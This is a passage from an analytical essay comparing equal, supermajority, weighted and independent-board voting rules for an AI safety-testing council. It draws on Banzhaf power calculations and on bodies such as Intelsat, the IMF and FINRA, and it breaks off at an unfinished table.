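The first column of percentages uses Rae's and Taylor's conditions, and the next two use Condorcet's. Requiring four votes out of five cuts dangerous releases by about four fifths compared with a simple majority, while still letting through roughly half of the safe models and giving no single member a veto.

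Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this reasoning on 28 language models that accepted or rejected claims, mathematical solutions and computer code. They chose thresholds on half of the items and scored them on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to how serious each type of error was reduced the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for correlation reduced it slightly further, to 50.77. The best threshold was higher when false approvals were more serious. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks when members' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

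But a higher threshold also makes blocking possible again. A two-thirds rule in a body of five requires four votes, so A and B together could stop the council from publishing a finding about either of them. For publication, this gives up the main advantage of equal votes. A supermajority is better suited to approving something risky than to revealing a problem.

### Bodies that count members equally

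CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the best-known example of equal votes over expensive shared equipment. Its council has two delegates from each member state, one for the government and one for its scientists, according to a Chatham House discussion of whether AI needs a similar institution. Each state has one vote, although financial contributions depend on national income and differ greatly. The council normally decides by simple majority. Chatham House says this arrangement keeps any one state from abusing its position and offers some protection against capture by special interests.

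Large payers sometimes accept equal votes, as they do at CERN, at least for fundamental physics. But CERN's members are governments, and none of them sells a product that the laboratory might find unsafe. For A and B, the council would be both a shared facility and a judge of their products.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, approves draft international standards by supermajority. At least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members of the responsible committee must be in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If only participating members vote, the second condition is stricter. A draft with 20 votes for and 10 against meets the first but fails the second, because a third of the votes are negative. The example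 council could usefully adopt the requirement for technical reasons, so that a developer voting against a test would have to explain what was wrong with it.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board advises the European Commission and the EU's member states on applying the EU's AI Act. Its rules of procedure (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024) give each state one vote, so Malta counts for as much as Germany. The Commission's AI Office runs the secretariat and attends without a vote. The Board seeks consensus, which the chair may declare unless a member objects. Any member can demand a formal vote, in which a proposal passes with a simple majority of the members.

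With 27 members, that means 14 votes in favour however many states attend, so an absent state in effect votes no. In a written vote, however, a state that fails to reply in time counts as agreeing. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to adopt its rules, as the European Commission's *Article 65* sets out, and the same majority to amend them. Its opinions are only advice, so a state that loses a vote gives up less than A would on a council that could publish a finding about A's model.

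### How MLCommons decides

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, is closer to the example council because companies and academics run its tests together. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, measures how well chatbots resist requests for dangerous or illegal help. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report in *AILuminate* that an open working group made the design decisions, including which hazards to cover, by consensus, while contractors mainly handled business and infrastructure. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, anyone may join the group, and its two chairs are an academic and a Google engineer who is also president of MLCommons. The group's public description includes no rule for voting if consensus fails.

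MLCommons' older benchmarks, MLPerf, measure the speed of AI hardware and software and have a written fallback. Under the 2024 MLPerf rules, the committee that reviews results first seeks "grudging consensus". If that fails, each organisation that has submitted results gets one vote, and a simple majority decides between two options. With three or more options, the committee compares them in pairs. If the comparisons go round in a circle, it picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. This method removes much of the chair's power over the order of votes. In the earlier example, it would rule out waiting but leave full publication and a summary tied. MLPerf breaks ties with the vote of a chair who has submitted no results or, as a last resort, with a random number generator.

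Members also vote on their own results. MLPerf defends this as a balance of interests, since a company's competitors sit on the same committee and vote too. A has one vote in five on its own model, and its recusal would leave four members, who could tie. But the defence holds only if rivals check one another. A and B compete for customers, yet they may share an interest in keeping safety findings private, in which case A's vote would add to B's.

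Ghosh and colleagues describe the MLCommons board of directors as balancing academia, small companies and large companies. Representatives of voting members can stand and vote in board elections, and the 2024 results included a seat reserved for an academic (Kanter 2024, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*).

But not every member has a vote. The membership terms in MLCommons' *Get Involved*, which applied before a dues increase planned for June 2025, gave votes to companies with at least ten employees and to academics, who joined free. Non-profit and governmental organisations joined as observers without votes, though large ones paid $90,000 a year, the same as large companies. If the example council copied these terms, A and B would vote, U could vote through a member of its faculty, and G and C would have no vote. The developers would then hold two of the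 three votes, even though every vote counted equally.

### Objections and replies

A head count is only as fair as the list of members. If A and B persuade the council to admit two friendly developers, developers will hold four of the seven votes, even though the voting rule hasn't changed. Admitting two more civil-society groups instead would tilt the council just as far the other way. The number of votes per organisation can also depend on how a body divides its members into groups. At SPEC, a consortium that produces computer benchmarks, a company that belongs to two technical groups may cast two votes for each open board seat.

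Founders can make this harder. MLPerf allows a company and its affiliates only one vote between them. The OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for computing infrastructure, bars organisations under common control from holding separate memberships in its two top tiers. It defines control as owning more than half of the voting shares, which would cover A's subsidiary but not a start-up in which A owns 30 per cent or a charity that depends on B's donations. A council would need to ask about funding as well as ownership.

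Admission can also have its own threshold. CERN's convention requires existing members to agree unanimously before a new state joins. With a four-vote threshold in the example council, A and B would need two of the other three members to admit an ally, and G, U and C would need A or B. Observer status also includes newcomers without changing the balance of votes. The European AI Board gave it to Moldova, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. None of this helps if the founding list is lopsided, so a prospective member should probably argue harder about who joins than about the threshold.

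A and B would object most strongly that a majority with little at stake can impose large costs on a few members. Suppose a new test would cost A and B 10 units each in staff and computing time, and would be worth 2 units each to G, U and C. It would pass by three votes to two, although the members together would lose 14 units. Rae's and Taylor's result does not answer this objection, because everyone knows beforehand who will bear the cost.

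One remedy is to make the voters share the cost. If the common budget covers the 20 units, G pays 15 per cent, or 3 units, for something worth 2. G now has a reason to vote no, and the proposal to run the test fails. The founders could also bar any majority from deciding some matters, such as orders to disclose a model's parameters.

G, U and C may also have a lot at stake. A can put a price on its engineers' time, while the harm to people who use a dangerous model is harder to price and may be far larger. If C speaks for those people, the test may be worth much more than 2 units to them, and the majority that adopts it may be right. Equal votes can't measure either stake, and a developer that loses too many votes on costly matters may leave.

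## The case for weighted voting

If the example council weights votes by funding, the test that would cost A and B 10 units each fails by 70 votes to 30. Members that pay little can no longer commit the money of members that pay a lot. Supporters of weighted voting argue more broadly that a company or government that pays most of the bill, carries most of the risk or could do the work alone will join only if its votes reflect that.

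Small members may have reason to agree. A can test its models in its own laboratory, but C has none. If equal votes keep A from joining, the council loses 40 per cent of its budget and its access to A's models, leaving C with an equal vote on a much weaker body. C might reasonably prefer 5 votes in 100 on a council that includes A.

Governments have joined institutions that gave them few votes. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, founded in 2016, weights votes by contribution, and Britain joined with about 3 per cent of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1 per cent, according to Forethought. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, apparently lost the United States as a member by refusing weighted votes. Forethought cautions that governments may accept weighted voting only in lending institutions, or only where members contribute substantial sums. Members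 of a testing council would contribute such sums.

Forethought also cites a 1980 finding by the legal scholar Zamora that the most efficient international agencies used weighted votes and reached the most consensus. Zamora attributed their success to narrow functions that threatened no member, objective criteria for decisions and highly competent staff. These factors may explain the agencies' success better than weighted voting does, and a council that publishes findings about its members' products would lack the first, a narrow function that threatens no member.

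### What to count

Weighted voting spread after the First World War in organisations that managed commodity trade, partly because exports and imports were an obvious basis for allocating votes. An AI testing council has no such obvious basis. The table gives invented votes for the example council under four criteria.

| Criterion | A | B | G | U | C | Pairs with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
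| Funding | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 | A and B, or A and G |
| Use of the test facility | 35 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 5 | A and B, or A and U |
| Technical capability | 25 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 5 | U with A or B |
| Exposure to harm | 5 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 | G and C |

Weighting votes by funding favours the developers. Contributions are easy to audit, and the rule gives every member a reason to contribute more money, which a new facility needs. But it also lets B buy votes by raising its contribution.

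Weighting votes by use favours whoever runs the most tests, which could include U as well as the developers. On an incident database, the heaviest users might be researchers and campaigners. A member could run pointless tests to gain votes, although this costs money if its bill also depends on use. The distribution of votes also depends on how use is defined, as it did at Intelsat.

Weighting votes by technical capability would favour U and the developers, but someone would have to assess that capability. Whether members with a better record of accurate judgments should have more votes is a separate question. Weighting votes by exposure to harm would favour G and C. This may be the fairest basis for decisions about danger, but nobody can measure exposure precisely, and A could object that nobody elected C to speak for the people at risk.

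### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its voting power. The usual measure is the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf used in 1965 to attack weighted voting in local government. The index counts a member's swings, which are the cases where the other members' yes votes fall short of the quota and the member's own votes would make up the difference.

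Take the funding weights and a quota of 51. The four members other than G can vote in 16 ways. G's 15 votes change the result when the others' yes votes total between 36 and 50, which happens in five cases:

- A alone votes yes (40 votes).
- A and C vote yes (45).
- A and U vote yes (50).
- B and U vote yes (40).
- B, U and C vote yes (45).

B's 30 votes change the result when the other members' yes votes total between 21 and 50. This also happens in five cases: G and U (25), all three small members (30), A alone (40), A and C (45), and A and U (50). B therefore has the same power as G, despite having twice as many votes. The five members have 25 swings in total, and a member's index is its share of that total.

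| Member | Votes | Swings, quota 51 | Share of power | Swings, quota 70 | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 11 | 44% | 9 | 47% |
| B | 30 | 5 | 20% | 7 | 37% |
| G | 15 | 5 | 20% | 1 | 5% |
| U | 10 | 3 | 12% | 1 | 5% |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4% | 1 | 5% |

B would have more influence with equal votes than with votes weighted by funding. With one vote per member and a simple majority, each member can change the outcome by switching its vote in six of 16 cases. B pays 30 per cent of the budget, but with funding weights and a quota of 51, it can do so in only five.

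At a quota of 70, a proposal needs either both developers or A with all three small members, so A gains a veto. The small members' combined share of power falls from 36 to 16 per cent, although nobody's votes have changed. A's swings fall from 11 to 9, since proposals it supports now fail more often. A's share of power still rises because the total number of swings falls by a larger proportion.

Under weighted voting, a member can have a vote that never affects the outcome. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

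The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If A and B always vote together, G, U and C have no power at either quota. If they always oppose each other, and the rest vote at random, G decides the result five times in eight at a quota of 51. Before agreeing to any weights, a small member should therefore ask how often the developers are likely to disagree.

### Penrose's square-root rule

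In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a different basis for weights in assemblies whose delegates represent populations. If N people vote independently and are each equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that one person's vote decides the majority is about √(2/(πN)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of N. Someone in a country with four times as many people as another therefore has half the chance of deciding how their country's delegate votes. To give everyone equal influence, that delegate needs twice the voting power.

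If G's country has 64 million people and an institute from a country of 16 million joins the council, weights based on population would favour G by four to one, and Penrose's rule would do so by two to one. The rule applies to power, so the council would still have to calculate the index and adjust the votes until each member's power matched the rule. In 2007 Poland pressed for square-root weights in the Council of the European Union, but the other governments did not adopt them.

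People in one country share news and political parties, so their votes are not independent. If opinion within countries moves together, a single vote is decisive even less often in a large country, and the argument supports weights more nearly proportional to population. Penrose's reasoning also assumes that people control their delegate by voting. A may have hundreds of millions of users, but they do not elect A's representative, and the public does not elect C's either.

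A council could still take the square root of each member's funding, simply to shrink the differences. A would then have 2.8 times as many votes as C, instead of eight times as many. With a simple majority, each developer would have 29 per cent of the voting power and each small member 14 per cent.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is the best historical case of weighted voting over a new technology where one member was dominant. The United States could have built a satellite system alone. COMSAT, the private company Congress had created to build one, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before other countries had signed an agreement.

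Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as one model for building advanced AI jointly and explains why the American government shared control of the satellite network. The government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and a network that reached developing countries. It expected the telephone company AT&T, left to itself, to serve only rich countries. It also needed other governments to build or permit ground stations. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology.

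The 1964 interim agreement on communications satellites gave each member votes equal to its percentage share of the costs. Negotiators estimated the shares from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, such as those to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share. The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) puts that share at 61 per cent. The treaty limited later members to 17 per cent in total, which would have reduced the American share to about 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 per cent, but only the higher figure fits its statement that the United States could never fall below half.

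The governing committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the charges to users, needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more.

At the start, the European members held 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so the Europeans could block a proposal by voting together. The 8.5 votes that sufficed after 60 days exactly matched the total held by the other three countries, so the negotiators very likely chose that number deliberately.

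The lower figure applied only to some decisions about the first phases of the system: the type of satellite, budget items, contracts and launches. The 12.5 requirement never fell for decisions on charges or the terms for new members, so a united Europe could block those proposals indefinitely. Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

Members received satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to the inventions and technical data. When bids for a contract were comparable, the treaty favoured spreading the work among members roughly in proportion to their shares. The United States got the type of satellite it wanted, and Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, five years after the treaty opened for signature. In return for early control, the Americans had promised to negotiate a permanent treaty, which everyone expected to suit them less.

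INTELSAT's permanent treaty took effect in 1973, and COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979. Investment shares now followed actual use of the system. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out a board of about twenty governors, none of whom could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The other governors divided any excess equally.

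If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive proposal could pass with two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes they held. The United States therefore no longer had a veto, since 17 governors on a board of 20 could overrule it and two allies.

Smaller members gained in other ways. Groups of at least five members from one region could claim a seat on the board whatever their combined share, though the number of these seats was limited. Each member had one vote in the two larger bodies, one for governments and one for the telecommunications organisations that invested. Forethought describes voting in the second body as weighted, but the treaty text does not.

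The United States stayed in Intelsat for decades after losing its veto, which suggests that a dominant member can tolerate a cap on its votes while the service is valuable to it. Regional satellites and undersea cables later gave rich countries alternatives. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same kind of use, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries got the lower prices too. Rich countries lost interest in supporting Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001. Its board also had an easier job than a testing council would, because it did not have to judge whether its largest member's products were safe.

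### The IMF and ITER

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives every member an equal number of basic votes, which together make up about 5 per cent of the total. The remaining votes are weighted by each country's financial share in the IMF, which members negotiate with the help of a formula. The formula combines the size of the country's economy, its openness to trade and finance, the variability of its foreign receipts, and its reserves.

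Changes to these shares need 85 per cent of the votes. Under Article XXVIII of the Fund's Articles of Agreement, most amendments to the treaty need a double majority of three fifths of the members and 85 per cent of the votes. The United States holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes, which makes it the only country that can block such a change alone.

In the example council, a quota of 85 would give both A and B a veto. G, with 15 votes, would just miss getting one because the other four members hold exactly 85. If G raised its contribution by one percentage point, it could block any change to the charter. Members will bargain hard over a point like that, even though it would barely affect the budget.

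ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, decides little by weighted vote. Its members' weights reflect their contributions. The European Union pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9 per cent each. If ITER decided everything by a simple majority of such weights, the EU could win with any one partner, while the other six could defeat it only by voting together. The EU would have 62 of the 74 swings (cases in which one member's withdrawal would make a winning coalition lose), or 84 per cent of the voting power.

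The other members have avoided that danger by requiring unanimity for the most important decisions. According to Forethought, these include the budget, cost-sharing, new members, the choice of director-general, amendments and the weighted voting system itself. Weighted voting therefore applies only to the remaining decisions. This may be why governments with such different contributions could accept it, but it also makes ITER weak evidence that weighted voting can settle serious disputes.

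### Paid membership tiers

Technology foundations often tie votes to money without giving members different numbers of votes. They sell levels of membership, and only some levels include a seat on the governing body. One example is the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open standards for AI agents. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The prices below are for organisations that are already Linux Foundation members.

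| Tier | Price | Say in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat; all eight places are taken |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

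The gap in representation between Platinum and Gold members is much larger than the gap in price. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, names 18 new Gold members and one Gold representative on the board. At the listed price, those 18 would together pay $3.6 million for a share of one seat, while a Platinum member gets a whole seat for $350,000. The technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, has one representative from each Platinum member and none from the other tiers.

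The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that 12 new members joined the free Associate tier that May. If the example council copied these terms, G, U and C could all join free, and A and B would have all the votes. Even C has one swing under funding weights, but Associate members have none, so this system is harsher to small members than openly weighted votes would be.

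The foundation's governance has some merits. Each Platinum member has one seat, whatever its size, and members at every level can join the working groups. Rivals have also cooperated there, with OpenAI and Anthropic producing a shared standard for interactive tools inside chatbots within two months of the foundation's launch in December 2025. Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon, credits the foundation's neutral governance. But companies can usually ignore such a standard if they dislike it, while the public cannot opt out of the risk from a dangerous model that passed a weak test.

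The Appia Foundation is closer to safety testing. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June to write criteria for assessing whether AI systems meet standards and regulations. Its first members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, testing firms and an insurer. The Appia Foundation says it has three membership levels (Steering, General and Contributor) and will have an advisory board for academia, government and civil society.

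Appia's public description does not give its voting rule, but its host, the Joint Development Foundation, has a standard charter with the same three membership levels. The version in the foundation's *Membership Agreement* for a patent-data project excludes General members and Contributors from the Steering Committee, which governs the project. The committee seeks consensus, and if that fails, a decision needs the votes of three quarters of the Steering Members who have attended at least half of the last four meetings. Each Steering Member has one vote. Projects can charge for Steering and General membership, though this one did not.

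Unless Appia has changed these terms, the companies on the Steering Committee can decide how to assess AI systems, including their own, without the vote of any lower-level member. General members can still help write the specifications in working groups, which may matter more from day to day than a formal vote. An advisory board would let G, U and C give their opinions but not block decisions.

A body can also charge fees without selling votes. OASIS Open (2023), a consortium that develops technical standards, gives each voting organisation at most one vote in consortium-wide ballots.

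### Limits on the power of money

Funding weights let A and B buy control over the rules for their own products. With 70 votes, they could reject a demanding test, keep a bad result private and, unless the charter restricts amendments, change the charter. Even members that benefit from the developers' money may then see little reason to respect the council's decisions. The weaknesses Forethought expects of weighted voting include lower compliance and a higher risk that powerful members will exploit weaker ones.

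The usual remedies are basic votes, caps and a minimum number of supporting members. Their effects on power can be surprising, as the table shows.

| Rule | A | B | G | U | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding weights, simple majority | 44% | 20% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 per cent basic votes, simple majority | 38% | 23% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| 50 per cent basic votes, simple majority | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
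| Funding weights, two thirds of votes | 47% | 37% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two thirds of votes from at least three members, or any four members | 30% | 30% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Basic votes on the IMF's scale would give each member one vote and distribute the other 95 by funding. C's power roughly doubles. U's votes rise from 10 to 10.5, but its power falls because B, G and C together now have 50.5 votes and can pass a proposal without U. Capping A at 35 votes and dividing the excess equally has the same effect on each member's power. Founders who want to help a particular small member should therefore calculate its swings as well as its votes.

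The last rule is a small version of Intelsat's. It raises the three small members' combined power to 39 per cent, from 16 per cent under a plain two-thirds majority. Neither developer can block a proposal alone, but the small members still need at least one developer's vote to pass anything.

None of these rules would let G, U and C publish a finding that A and B both oppose. This joint veto might persuade A and B to join. It seems acceptable for budgets and shared equipment, where the developers' own money is at stake, but it is much harder to accept for safety findings, where most of the possible harm falls on other people.

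Voting weights also tend to stay the same after the facts that justified them have changed. The World Bank aligned votes with ownership shares at its founding, when those shares roughly matched what each country paid. Forethought quotes an assessment that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence "out of proportion to their current costs". At the IMF, governments agreed in 2010 to move shares towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

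The IMF reviews its shares at least every five years, but a scheduled review is not enough to update them if the members that would lose votes can block the result. Intelsat's permanent treaty tied shares to use, so they could change without a new political agreement each time. A testing council could recalculate its voting weights in the same way, every year, from the previous three years' payments.

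A deadline for renegotiating the weights also needs a default in case members miss it. Intelsat's interim treaty set a target of January 1970 for a permanent arrangement, but kept the old weights in force until one took effect, three years late. The example council could instead return to equal votes if its members did not agree on new weights by a fixed date, which would give the developers the most to lose from delay.

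A might refuse such a clause. The American government accepted renegotiation partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink, and its influence with it. A developer that expects its lead to grow has less reason to agree. It would probably prefer annual recalculation, since its votes would rise with its payments. The other members would then need a cap.

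## The case for an independent board

Under most of the voting rules above, A and B vote on the safety of their own products. Supporters of an independent board think nobody should vote on a finding that affects them. They want the council to appoint people with no stake in the result, give them instructions and accept their findings.

Suppose the council decides by simple majority, with one vote per member, whether to release a dangerous model developed by A. A votes for release because it wants to sell the model, and B does too because it wants the same treatment for its own next model. G, U and C judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time. The model is released if at least one of them is wrong, which happens 65.7 per cent of the time. If A and B recuse themselves, two of the other three must be wrong, and the figure falls to 21.6 per cent. A board of five equally accurate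 outsiders would release the model 16.3 per cent of the time.

Most of the improvement comes from removing the developers' votes, and recusal would do that without a board. But G, U and C also have interests. G's government may want A to beat foreign rivals, U may depend on A for research grants, and C may raise money by campaigning against AI companies. A is unlikely to recuse itself and leave the decision to them, but it might accept a board of outsiders.

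### Who appoints the board

Who appoints the board then becomes the important choice. If the council fills three seats by weighted majority, A and B choose all three members, but if it uses equal votes and a simple majority, G, U and C do. The council would therefore face the same dispute about voting rules as before, except that the winners would now gain control for years.

The council could instead require four votes out of five for each appointment. A and B would need two of the small members, and the small members would need A or B, so only candidates acceptable to both sides would be appointed. But either side could also block an appointment. If the sitting member stays on until the council agrees, the side that prefers that member gains from delay. If the seat stays vacant, whoever fears the board most gains. A charter could avoid both problems by letting an outsider, such as a national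 science academy, choose after 60 days.

Another option is to let the board choose its own successors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that an overseer should control its own membership. They also want irrevocable funding, published reasons, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about social media posts. By their account, it has issued more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted about three quarters of the recommendations at least in part. This is good evidence that a company can keep operating when outsiders have the power to overrule it. However, restoring a post has little effect on Meta's business, whereas a testing board could delay a developer's main product.

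### How FINRA works

The main American proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. The firms fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it and rules on changes to its governance.

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people. One is the chief executive, ten come from the industry, and the rest are public governors from outside it. Firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. Each firm votes only for candidates in its own size category, so small firms cannot use their numbers to take the large firms' seats. The other three industry seats are reserved for particular kinds of business, such as firms affiliated with investment companies.

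The board, not the firms, appoints the public governors from candidates its Nominating Committee puts forward. Governors serve three-year terms, generally no more than two in a row. Under the by-laws, if a governor changes jobs and no longer fits the category of the seat, and staying would upset the required balance, the other governors can end the term by majority vote, as FINRA explains.

The public majority on FINRA's board is thin. One FINRA announcement lists 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and the chief executive's, which makes 23, but gives the total as 22. On a board of 23, the public governors can win a vote 12 to 11 without anyone else's support. If one of them sides with the industry governors, the vote is tied at 11 and the chief executive decides. If two do, the industry side wins however the chief executive votes. A public majority also doesn't guarantee a public chair. In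 July 2026, FINRA re-elected Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, as chair (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had not overseen the Nasdaq stock market properly and was unduly influenced by the firms trading there. FINRA's public seats originated in the SEC's order, which required substantial representation from outside the industry. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026), FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November to let it replace the public majority with an industry majority of one or two, on a board of 13 to 20 members. FINRA argues that its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff now control enforcement decisions, and that the board would benefit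 from more industry expertise.

On a 13-member board, the industry would have seven seats and could win every vote alone, while on a 20-member board it would have ten and need one more vote. Industry governors could also hold a majority on the nominations committee. If that committee still chose the candidates for public seats, the industry would be selecting the people who are supposed to check it.

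The decision belongs to the SEC, which has had two commissioners, both Republicans, and three vacancies since October, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's One-Commissioner Quorum Rule* (2026). Under a change described in the SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement*, one commissioner can act alone if the other is disqualified. Unless the president fills some seats first, two people or even one could remove a safeguard that has lasted thirty years. A testing council that relies on an outside supervisor to keep its board independent should therefore consider how stable that supervisor is.

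FINRA still draws criticism despite the public majority on its board. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a former enforcement chief who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to comply. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year after gaining the power to do so. SLCG estimates that at least 13 firms deserved the label. Its clients have an interest in a high count, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled none. In PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*, a witness accuses FINRA of appeasing the industry at investors' expense. If these critics are even partly right, a regulator can be lenient even when public governors outnumber industry governors.

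### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. It would be a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

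"Up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model two days before launch would still comply. The essay also does not specify the board's size, voting rule or method of appointment. A board that "includes" independent experts could have two of them among fifteen members. The stronger promise of an independent majority comes from *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an Axios article based on an interview. Hassabis envisages winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, sitting alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

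The board would set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", and so decide which companies the rules cover. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis expects the board to write its first tests in consultation with those developers, so the companies would at first help design the tests for their own models. He expects it to build secret tests of its own later.

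Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with volunteers, but criticised the plan for lacking a precise route to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

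The American government was soon considering its own version, an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would supervise the new body. Kahn notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators.

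The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese-language account of the same reporting, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

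On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight and launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

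李 gives the fullest list of the Authority's intended duties, which are to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for the job.

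The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December 2026, and they have not published a charter, a list of board members or a voting rule. The press has reported only possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both. Beth Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR, was a possible scientific adviser.

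Some of these people have criticised AI companies or worked for governments that might regulate them, and they could well be independent-minded. But three developers are drawing up the list. This is like A and B choosing the example council's board before inviting G, U and C to join. The SEC could order FINRA's predecessor to seat outsiders, but without government oversight, nobody could give the Authority such an order.

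Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor of the leading American AI developers, accused them of forming a "cartel" and said the dispute was over who writes the rules. Cohere would gain from lighter rules on smaller companies, but the complaint is reasonable. Meta and many open-source developers will probably escape the first round of evaluations, but the Authority's benchmarks could cover them later, and they might then face standards that their rivals wrote.

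### Funding and composition drift

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) paper by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, accepts the FINRA model as a reasonable start but warns that its details could ruin it. It compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold debt paid the agencies that rated it, so an agency that gave honest low ratings risked losing customers.

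They also warn of "composition drift", in which a board keeps the required number of public members, but those members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. For instance, a public member might buy shares in a developer or begin to hope for a job there.

The table shows how much this could harm a five-person board's decisions on whether to release a model. Members without a conflict are right 70 per cent of the time, while members who have drifted vote for release whatever the evidence.

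| Members who have drifted | Dangerous model passes, 3 votes needed | Dangerous model passes, 4 votes needed | Safe model passes, 4 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
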